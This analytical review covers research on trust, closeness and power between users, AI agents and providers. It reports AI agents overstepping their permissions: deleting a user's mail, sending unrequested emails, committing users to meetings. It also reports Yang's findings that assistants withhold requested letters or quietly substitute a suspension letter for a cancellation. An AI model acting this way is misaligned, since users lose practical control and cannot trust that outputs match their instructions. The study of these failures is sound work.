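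Across all traps, the version without guardrails kept trust in 88% of runs, and the guardrails added about 6 points, a gain small enough to be chance. Three models with only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user kept trust in 59% to 75% of runs. They had the same tools as Fo and access to the same facts, so most of Fo's advantage came from the other things Wajo had built around the model. These include Fo's instructions, whose effect Wajo did not test separately. In the transcripts, the agent with guardrails still decided to send many of the same unrequested emails, but the software held them until the user answered. Where no guardrail applied, such as when someone proposed a meeting, Fo committed the user as readily as the version without guardrails did.

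These percentages also don't measure the risk on an ordinary errand, which may not contain a trap. If one errand in 50 contained a trap like these, 1,000 errands would include 20 traps, and at the measured rates OpenClaw would overstep about five times and Fo about once. Nobody knows the real share, and Olieslagers and colleagues did not measure how often actual users experience violations. None of their traps involved deleting data, so the scores don't measure how either agent would handle an inbox as large as Yue's.

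## Whether feeling close to an agent makes people trust it more

Summer Yue said she grew overconfident because OpenClaw had worked well for weeks. People might also trust an agent because it is friendly, seems to care about them and remembers their children's names. In experiments, people felt closer to a language model when its manner was warmer, but warmth raised their trust much less than apparent competence did. Few studies have tested whether closeness also changes what people let an agent do.

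### Closeness, disclosure and access

Intimacy with an agent can mean three things. Felt closeness is the user's sense of a personal relationship with it. Disclosure is what the user chooses to tell it. Access is what the agent can see because the user has connected it to their files or mail.

People can give an agent access to private information without feeling close to it. Someone who connects an invoice agent to their mailbox exposes their medical letters on the first day, perhaps without ever chatting with the agent. Someone else may tell a companion chatbot about their divorce every evening and feel close to it, but never give it access to their files.

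Access also runs one way, since the agent can read ten years of mail while the user learns nothing comparable about the agent or the company that runs it. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) distinguish "weak access", in which a system merely acquires personal information, from "strong access", in which somebody perceives or understands it. Even an agent that understands nothing can pass information to people who understand it, such as the provider's staff. A user who feels they are confiding only in a discreet agent may therefore be wrong about who can see what they share.

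People tend to share more about themselves with an AI system as their relationship with it continues. Register and colleagues cite a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which seeing the chatbot as humanlike and authentic encouraged users to share more. Other studies they cite found that people became more comfortable sharing as they got used to an AI system, although this effect wore off with simpler social robots. Some people hold back because the system makes them uneasy or they worry about privacy, so Register and colleagues call their predictions tentative.

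If people who disclose more to an agent also trust it more, that doesn't show that closeness caused the trust, because people also disclose things for other reasons. Some have privacy fatigue, meaning they are so tired of managing personal information that they stop guarding it, much as they stop reading permission prompts. Others disclose things to help the agent do its job. A user who tells the agent which plumber she uses makes it more likely to pay the right one, which gives her a good reason to trust it more.

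More access can even reduce trust, as it did in the group chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied how a chatbot behaved and measured how much people trusted it and how close they felt to it. The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 short exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0 on one topic. For 58 of them, instructions to the model set its warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the instructions varied its cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings).

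Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. To rate closeness, they chose from pictures of two circles, representing themselves and the AI, that overlapped to different degrees. The table shows how much the ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Quality | Rise in trust | Rise in closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | 0.41 |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 0.76 |
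| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable change | 0.27 |

Warmth and competence both raised closeness, but competence mattered almost four times as much as warmth for trust. Going from medium to maximal warmth made no reliable difference to trust, so making an already friendly agent friendlier might not make people trust it more.

Affective empathy increased closeness without increasing trust, and so did some conversation topics. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated their closeness at 2.51, compared with 1.68 for those who discussed biology or history, but their trust did not differ reliably. That comparison included only 58 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference in trust, but if closeness strongly increased trust, some sign of it should have appeared.

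The instructions given to the model probably exaggerate the effect of warmth on trust. They described warmth as including "friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness, and sincerity", so a version told to be warm was also told to seem trustworthy. The competence instructions mentioned confidence as well as skill, and Kadambi and colleagues did not report whether the answers were correct. Participants may have trusted the competent versions because the answers were better, in which case their trust was well calibrated, or because the answers sounded more confident.

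Two exchanges are also a poor substitute for a relationship. Even on personal topics, average closeness stayed in the lower part of the scale. An agent that someone has used every day for a year might affect them differently.

### Humanlike design in different countries

A friendly tone is one of many features that can make software seem human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphism, a person's tendency to see human qualities in something, from anthropomorphic design, the deliberate use of humanlike features such as names, voices and emotional language. Language models encourage anthropomorphism even without such features, because people are used to fluent language coming from someone with thoughts and feelings. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing faces in clouds, and suggest that knowing the other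 party is a program may not prevent it.

The largest test of whether humanlike design increases trust found no overall effect. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the second, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday subjects. One group got a chatbot with a robot icon and a steady, factual style. A second got one with a human icon, a name such as Alex, an informal tone and varying response speeds. A third got one that showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. A fourth got one that combined the features of the second and third.

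People rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points more humanlike than the plain one on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it. But their ratings of its competence and intelligence were not reliably higher, and they did not entrust more to it in a trust game.

In a trust game, a player decides how many points to hand to a partner, who can then share the proceeds or keep them. Participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and the outcome affected their pay. They entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of less than 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers did this work at Google, which sells chatbots and benefits from evidence that humanlike design is not generally risky, but that conflict of interest doesn't account for such a precise result.

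The effects on stated trust differed between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less when it had the name, icon and informal style without the added warmth. Some of these differences could be chance, because each country had only about 100 people per version and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared several outcomes in each country. They describe the differences as exploratory. The overall result is much firmer, but it comes from chats about subjects like food, in which nobody needed the chatbot to do anything.

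### From a friendly manner to fewer checks

Closeness could still lead people to give an agent too much autonomy. A warm manner may make the agent seem well-meaning, and the user may take that as a sign of ability, expect fewer mistakes and check its work less. Someone who has never seen the agent handle a forged invoice may wrongly treat its friendliness as evidence that it would handle one well.

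Some evidence suggests that people link humanlike qualities with good will. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant built into a Reddit page. People who saw it as more humanlike also rated it as more benevolent, even after the researchers adjusted for how intelligent it seemed. But participants gave these ratings at about the same time, so feeling that the assistant was on their side may instead have made them see it as more human.

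The cross-national experiment, which did assign people to different designs, gives less support. The humanlike versions did not increase people's sense that the chatbot shared their goals. The trust game should also have picked up any belief in the chatbot's good will, since a player's return depends on the partner's willingness to share, not its skill.

Humanlike features can also lower trust, because something that seems to have intentions may have bad ones. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, describe an experiment in which Kim and McGill put human eyes on gambling machines. People who felt powerful saw less risk in the machines with eyes, while people who felt powerless saw more. Fear of betrayal could explain the second reaction, since players can imagine that a machine with eyes is cheating them, but would see losing to an ordinary machine as bad luck.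 This is an interpretation, because the experiment, as Reani and colleagues describe it, measured perceived risk rather than fear of betrayal.

The evidence is less clear on whether people treat good will as a sign of ability. After adjusting for perceived intelligence, Mao and colleagues found no reliable link among the Reddit users between seeing the assistant as humanlike and rating its ability highly. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, however, the maximal warmth instructions raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.40 points.

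The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered for trust. Let a be the trust gained for each extra point of perceived competence, and b the trust gained for each extra point of perceived warmth. The maximal competence instructions raised perceived competence by 2.97 points and perceived warmth by 0.86. The warmth instructions raised them by 0.40 and 2.83. If the instructions affected trust only through these two ratings, then

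2.97a + 0.86b = 2.31

0.40a + 2.83b = 0.60

which gives a ≈ 0.75 and b ≈ 0.11. Of the 0.60 points of trust that warmth added, about 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 came from making the chatbot seem more competent. On this estimate, good will does stand in for ability, but it accounts for only half of a small effect. Some of the warm answers may also have been better answers, which would make the higher competence ratings reasonable.

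People may rely on a humanlike manner more when they can't judge the work themselves. Reani and colleagues had 1,256 people use more or less humanlike versions of an AI system for financial decisions. People who saw the system as more humanlike had more emotional trust in it and more trust in its competence, and through this trust they saw less risk in following its advice. For people who knew little about finance, seeing the system as humanlike raised their trust in its competence, which lowered the risk they saw. For those who knew more about finance, seeing the system as humanlike went with seeing more risk.

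That pattern is worrying with agents, because people who know little about a task also have the most trouble checking the agent's work. But the analysis compared people by how humanlike they found the system, not by which version they got. Reani and colleagues chose this measure because two people can react differently to the same design. It also leaves open the possibility that people found the system more humanlike because they already trusted it.

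None of these experiments measured whether people checked less, which depends on more than trust. Under the rule for when to check, if a check costs $0.20 and an email has $200 at stake, an attentive reviewer should check it as long as the chance of an error is above about 1 in 900. If warmth lowers a user's estimate of the error rate from 1 in 50 emails to 1 in 100, the user trusts the agent more but should still check every email. Warmth would give users a reason to stop only if their estimate was already close to 1 in 900.

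Closeness could also reduce checking without changing what the user thinks of the agent's ability. People may find it awkward to go over a friend's work. An agent that feels like a colleague might also make them think about how trustworthy they seem, as a supposedly human partner did in the pasteurization experiment. A user could then stop checking the agent's payments while still expecting it to get some wrong, and researchers who asked only about trust would miss the change.

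### When a warmer model is less reliable

Warmth can also change how much trust a model deserves. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), cited by Kadambi and colleagues, found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. If such training also makes people trust the models more, the added trust is unwarranted.

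If a warmer agent is slightly less accurate and people trust it slightly more, they can seriously underestimate how often it makes mistakes. Suppose an invoice agent gets 95 payments in 100 right, and the bookkeeper expects exactly that. The provider replaces it with a warmer version that gets 92 right, but its manner leads her to expect 96. She now expects four wrong payments in every hundred and gets eight. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the changes in both accuracy and trust with the same model.

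A sycophantic agent could be particularly unhelpful with a suspicious invoice. If the account number has changed and the user writes "this one looks fine, just pay it", a good agent should point out the change. A sycophantic agent would pay, and the user might take its agreement as confirmation.

In a study of 58 people by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth made up some of the trust that a chatbot lost by being incompetent. Participants still trusted the incompetent versions far less overall, so warmth did not hide the problem. It added about as much trust when the chatbot was incompetent as when it was competent, though a sample this small could miss a difference. Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating to use. Their own tests don't support this, because they found no reliable interaction between warmth and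 competence for any of the main ratings.

A provider can make an agent warm without training that weakens the model. It could give the agent a friendly manner and check its payments separately, or keep jokes and sympathy out of permission prompts. Providers have a reason to prefer warmth, because people in the cross-national experiment wrote more to the more humanlike chatbot even though they didn't trust it more.

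### Studies of humanlike agents and delegation

The study closest to this question concerns agents that shop for people. In *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, Deng, Li and Zhang (2024) registered a plan to assign 1,000 to 1,500 people to one of four agents: a plain one, one that explains itself, one with humanlike features, or one with both. After interacting with the agent, participants would play a trust game with it.

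Three of the researchers listed on that registration later published a paper with Hao Ling at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. CHI 2026 map's *Trust Formation in AI Delegation*, an outside review of the paper, summarizes the main results of its two studies. In the online study of 900 people, adding humanlike features to an agent that explained itself reduced trust. But in the laboratory study of 57 people, participants most trusted the agent that had both explanations and humanlike features.

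According to the review, the paper's explanation is that social cues help only when people pay enough attention, which the researchers studied in the laboratory by tracking participants' eyes. That is plausible, since someone rushing through an online task may find a face and an explanation distracting. But people in a laboratory differ from people online in other ways, and the smaller study could have produced an unusual result by chance. The two results are a good reason not to assume that a name and a face will always make people trust a shopping agent more, or always make them trust it less.

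Even here, the outcome was trust in a game and in answers to questions. Deng and colleagues list trust and ratings of the agent as their main outcomes, not whether people would let it buy something without asking. The other experiments measured stated trust, perceived risk or points in a game. Such measures can differ from the permissions people grant, just as trust differs from reliance.

### An experiment that measures permissions

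To find out whether feeling close to an agent affects what people let it do, researchers could give people an agent for two weeks and record the permissions they grant it. Each participant would get a study mailbox full of realistic messages, along with a real budget, and would keep any money left at the end. The agent would sort mail, write replies and pay bills. At first it would ask before sending any email or making any payment, but participants could change these settings at any time.

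The researchers would randomly vary the agents' manner and accuracy. Half of the agents would be warm and ask about the participant's day, while the other half would be polite and practical. Within each half, some agents would make the right payment 99% of the time and others 90%. The warm and practical agents would have to take the same actions, make the same mistakes and give the same facts in their permission prompts. Otherwise, participants might respond to better information instead of warmth.

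Participants would see every evening which payments had been wrong, so they had a fair chance to learn how good their agent was. They would rate separately how close they felt to it, how well-intentioned they thought it was, and how capable they thought it was. The researchers would give every agent the same access at the start and count the things participants chose to tell it, to separate the effects of access and disclosure from those of closeness.

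The most important result would be the share of people who, by the end, let the agent pay without asking. The figures below are invented.

| | Agent right 99% of the time | Agent right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Practical manner | 40% | 15% |
| Warm manner | 50% | 40% |

Worse performance lowers the share by 25 percentage points with the practical agent but by only 10 with the warm agent. In that case, warmth would lead people to permit more and make their permissions depend less on how well the agent works, which is a step towards blind trust. If warmth instead raised the share by 10 points whether the agent performed well or badly, people would be more generous with a warm agent but just as sensitive to its mistakes.

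A study would need about 300 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the table at the usual significance threshold. That makes about 1,200 people, half as many as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited for their second experiment, but each would have to take part for two weeks instead of a few minutes.

People can keep the prompts on without reading them, so the researchers should also plant some wrong payments, such as one to a changed account number. They should record how many of these each group stops and how many correct payments it refuses. If users of the warm agent kept the same settings and gave it the same ability ratings but stopped fewer wrong payments, closeness would have reduced their checking without making them think the agent was more capable.

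## Who holds power between user, agent and provider

The permissions people grant an agent, whether because it works well or because they feel close to it, only partly determine who is in charge. Formal power is the ability to end the arrangement, for example by revoking the agent's access to the user's mailbox. Practical power is the ability to decide what happens in a given run, such as which invoice the agent pays and what it writes to a plumber. Felt power belongs to whoever seems to the user to be in charge.

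Summer Yue had formal power over OpenClaw the whole time, but the agent decided which emails to delete until she reached her Mac mini. She knew she had lost practical power because she could see the deletions continue.

A user can also lose practical power without noticing. Suppose the bookkeeper tells her agent to cancel the office cleaning contract. The agent has a year of messages in which she praised the cleaners, so it drafts a letter that pauses the contract instead. She skims the letter and approves it, believing she has cancelled the contract. She could have rejected the letter, and she can still revoke the agent's access, but the agent decided what happened to the contract.

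Wheeler and colleagues recommend letting users separately set how much of a task an AI carries out, how closely it works with them, how much it leads and who has final authority. The bookkeeper had final authority over the letter, but that authority only helps if she knows what she is approving.

### When an assistant's history with a user overrides an instruction

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this kind of failure "relational schema lock-in". Over many exchanges, an assistant forms an understanding of what a user wants, then lets that understanding override a new instruction without the user's authorization. This is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, because the assistant gives the user's past more weight than what they are saying now.

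Authorization matters because some users want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. In one of the public reports Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Another user asked for one more image prompt after already announcing several "final" attempts that day. The assistant refused because it took this as procrastination, which nobody had asked it to prevent.

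Yang then tested six models. Each spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether it had been right to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then changed position and asked for a letter or announcement reflecting the change. Without the earlier conversation, the five models tested this way wrote all 130 requested texts. After the conversation, the six models wrote 197 of 270. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4 of its 45 and GPT-5.5 wrote all 45. About a third (36%) of the texts the models did write contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or more conciliatory wording.

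The models did worse when a simulated founder decided mid-conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that merely paused or delayed the company's stock market listing.

Some of this resistance may have been reasonable. The executive gave no reason for reversing the decision about Alex, and a good human assistant might have asked for one. Unlike quietly changing the letter, asking leaves the decision with the user. The tests also can't show how common the problem is, because Yang designed the conversations to create a conflict.

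### An experiment with 360 people

Yang had 360 American adults manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They first worked with an assistant to write and send a letter urging others to invest. Later, the lead investor pulled out $6,000. All the participants then chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

Participants were randomly assigned to six groups, and the assistant followed a different script in each. It complied, resisted in one of three ways, asked whether the participant wanted its view, or supplied a letter that only suspended the investment. Participants could send the letter, request changes or hold it. Afterwards they said whether they wanted to cancel or suspend the investment.

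| Assistant's response | People | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Said they wanted to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 60 | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the person's earlier reasons | 62 | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Reopened the decision without citing them | 60 | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view | 61 | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
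| Openly resisted | 57 | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 60 | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

In the substitution group, 45 of the 60 people sent the suspension letter. Almost as many people sent a letter as when the assistant complied, so counting completed tasks would not have revealed the problem.

Open resistance made people less likely to send anything, but every letter they did send was a cancellation. They also kept practical power, since they could get the letter immediately by repeating the instruction. Some may have stuck with their original decision but not bothered to repeat the instruction, while others had second thoughts. Having second thoughts after an open challenge isn't a loss of control in the way that sending the wrong letter is.

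### Persuaded, inattentive or content

Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend, and 11 (24%) still said they wanted to cancel. Those 11 may have lost practical power without noticing, but this is uncertain because the mismatch was larger in the group whose compliant assistant did exactly what they asked. In that group, 26 people said afterwards that they wanted to suspend, and only 7 had sent nothing. So at least 19 of the 53 who sent a cancellation (36%) then said they wanted a suspension.

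Many participants were therefore probably content with either letter. All 360 chose to cancel, which suggests that the scenario left them little choice, so the decision may never have been firmly theirs. If 43% would have ended up wanting to suspend anyway, the substituted letter changed the stated wishes of roughly 27% of the group given it, or 16 people. They may have read the letter and decided that suspension was better, or sent it first and then adjusted their answer to match. Yang asked them only after they had acted, so the answers don't show which happened.

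Inattention probably contributed too. The letter appeared in full, but nothing marked the change. On a seven-point scale, people in this group rated the assistant's attempt to change their mind at 2.37, about the same as those whose assistant had complied (2.57). If they had noticed that the assistant had replaced their decision, many would presumably have given a higher rating, though someone who liked the change might not have. The money at stake was also imaginary, so they had less reason to read closely than a person ending a real contract.

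Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking people, just before they send the letter, what it will do to the investment. Inattentive people would answer that it cancels the investment, while people who were persuaded or content would know that it doesn't. Researchers could also tell another group what each of the two letters does and let them choose, to measure how many knowingly prefer a suspension.

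When an agent sends letters itself, the user might never see the text. Yang recommends that the system tell the user, outside the letter, about any material departure from the instruction and get explicit approval for it. The model may not report changes meant to be helpful, so a separate check would have to compare the letter with the instruction. Merely asking people whether they wanted advice made them less likely to finish the task, so Yang would keep such checks for decisions with high enough stakes.

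### Users who treat an AI as an authority

Some people knowingly hand over their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma, who led the project, and McCain list Anthropic as their affiliation, so the company helped study its own product.

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Treating an AI as an authority, which they call "authority projection", doesn't by itself meet this definition, just as deferring to a doctor isn't necessarily a mistake. They track it because it may make disempowerment more likely.

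One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest. In a mild case, the user might say "you're the expert on this". In a moderate case, the user regularly puts the AI's judgement above their own. In a severe case, the user treats the AI as a sovereign or a god, for example by submitting completely to its wisdom.

Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 3,900 conversations, or around 385 in the sample, and mild ones at about 1 in 175. Moderate cases were rarer than both, at about 1 in 8,500, whereas severe cases were the rarest for everything else the study measured. The classifier may have reacted to words like "master" more than to how much people deferred, and its known errors are consistent with this. When Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 of these conversations by the role the AI played, the second most common type had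 the roles reversed, with users making the AI call them "master".

Those errors inflate the count, but others reduce it. The first filter dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and the study couldn't detect people who defer without saying so. It also counted conversations, not users, so one person who asks Claude's permission every day could appear many times. Because the study left out technical work, it can't show how often developers let a coding agent overrule their judgement.

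A user who has the AI call him "master" may feel in charge but still send every message it drafts. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about 1 in 5,600 conversations that users had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users had full formal power, since they sent the messages themselves. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the AI.

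Anthropic concludes that people give up their autonomy voluntarily and that Claude goes along with it. This conclusion suits the company because it puts much of the responsibility on users. But Anthropic also reports that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. That finding is awkward for the company because it trains its models partly on what people like.

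### More autonomy as a gain or a threat

The same setting can make one user feel powerful and another feel pushed aside. *Power Calibration and Delegation in Human–Agentic AI Interaction* (Nguyen and Nallaperuma, 2026) proposes a model of how this could happen. The model draws on a psychological theory that having power makes people attend to rewards, while lacking it makes them attend to threats.

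In their model, an agent's autonomy affects how much decision-making power users feel they have. If the autonomy feels like a gain, users trust the agent more and delegate more next time. If it feels like a threat to their control, they resist, which psychologists call reactance, and delegate less. For example, when an agent starts paying routine invoices without asking, one bookkeeper might be glad to have her evenings free, while a colleague might feel shut out of the accounts.

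This is only a proposal. It could explain the regret of the students whose agent emailed a professor without asking them, but they may simply have wanted to check the text. Testing this would require varying the agent's autonomy while keeping its work the same, then measuring how powerful people feel and what they delegate next.

The closest evidence is about chatbots rather than agents, and it supports only part of the model. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Many said AI made them more capable, and this mattered more to them than its mistakes. One business owner's chatbot said it would make her a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

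In the proposed model, gaining power makes users trust AI more, and that trust leads them to delegate. Some of these users seem to have delegated without trusting it. After a chatbot gave him an invented figure in investment advice, a medical student said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Beacock and colleagues argue that people judged AI by what it did for them, not by whether it was reliable. Several participants also feared becoming dependent on AI or losing mental sharpness, but they didn't plan to change how they used it.

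The sample may exaggerate how forgiving people are, because it included only daily users, which excludes anyone who had given up on AI after a bad mistake. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded and helped run the study. The interviews also date from 2025, when few people used agents, so participants had rarely had an AI act in their accounts without asking, which is the experience that should provoke resistance.

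Power also means different things in the two papers. Nguyen and Nallaperuma mean the user's sense of deciding what happens in the interaction, while Beacock and colleagues mean a broader sense of being able to shape one's life. One can increase while the other decreases. For example, the bookkeeper may feel more capable because her agent now makes decisions she used to make herself.

### The provider's power

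The provider can change what the agent does without asking the user or the agent. It can withdraw the product, replace the model or change a default, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Users can stop using the product, but they usually can't keep the old version.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that a provider's power to unilaterally change how an AI interacts with its users is objectionable when the product invites a personal relationship. In February 2023, Replika's developer removed sexual roleplay, and users found their companions "cold" and "distant". In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT much more flattering overnight, then reversed the change within days.

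The names, memories and warm manner of companion apps lead users to expect what they would from a friend, including commitment and someone who will answer for breaking it. But the provider can rewrite how the companion behaves, or replace it while the relationship carries on, which no outsider can do to a friendship. A user who complains to the companion is complaining to something that didn't make the decision and can't answer for it. Lange concludes that it is wrong for providers to encourage these expectations while keeping the power to disappoint them, even if no update ever does harm.

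Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people for *The AI Amplifier Effect*, one of whom had been in a romantic relationship with an AI for four months. She described the platform and its regulators as an invisible hand "forever revising the terms of our belonging". Her AI partner told her, "As you exist, so do I commit myself." The AI had no power to keep that promise, and the interview contains no sign that the provider had made one.

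Lange argues that providers still have obligations to users who know they are dealing with a product. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't escape the resulting obligations by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract. The comparison is convincing for apps designed to create attachment, but weaker for general assistants that people have turned into companions themselves. For those, Lange claims only a weaker version of the wrong.

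### Defaults that protect inattentive users

A defender of providers could reply that the same power protects people who don't look after their own settings. Some default has to apply until the user chooses, and many users never choose. A good default can help people who don't know about a danger, much as separate test and live databases would have protected Jason Lemkin's records. In the experiment with planted commands, the automated check stopped far more of the commands than people did. Yang similarly argues that the system, not the user, should be responsible for making departures from an instruction visible.

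The reply is somewhat persuasive even for companions, since OpenAI could remove the flattery only with the same power it had used to introduce it. Lange can accept this, because he claims only that there is a serious reason against such designs, which other reasons can outweigh. The provider would still owe users notice and help with the change. But the reply holds only if the provider chooses its defaults well, and a company that earns more when agents do more has a reason to choose permissive ones.

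### How far the arguments apply to agents with access

Lange extends the argument to agents with long memories that people come to depend on over months, but not to plain tools. An agent that only pays invoices is closer to a tool. If an update makes it worse, the bookkeeper who uses it has reason to be annoyed, but not to feel betrayed. Lange also exempts companions that run on the user's own machine and under the user's control. OpenClaw wouldn't qualify for this exemption when it uses a provider's model, because the provider can still change the model's behavior.

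Users who give an agent access to their systems have a reason to object to model updates that doesn't depend on friendship. The bookkeeper switched off her approval prompts after checking forty payments. If the provider then replaces the model, the new one inherits her mailbox, bank connection and settings, although she has never tested it. Lange points out that when a companion's model is replaced, the conversation history continues with a different system. An agent's permissions continue too, so an update can cost users money as well as upset them.

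The case for protective defaults is also stronger for agents than for companion chatbots, because people mostly agree on what counts as harm from an agent. Hardly anyone wants an agent to pay a forger or delete a live database. Users disagree much more about whether removing sexual roleplay from a companion chatbot protects them.

Lange proposes independent review of updates, advance notice and a period in which users can opt out. With notice, the bookkeeper could test the new model on old invoices before it pays new ones. But notice does little for someone who ignores the message, and waiting a month to fix a security hole would leave all users exposed. A provider could instead tighten limits immediately and explain afterwards, but ask before loosening them. People who never answer would then keep the stricter setting.

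That rule is hard to apply when a change that gives the agent more autonomy also protects the user. For example, replacing permission prompts with an automated check may protect people who approve every prompt without reading it. If the provider waits for their consent, those who ignore the request will keep getting prompts they don't read.
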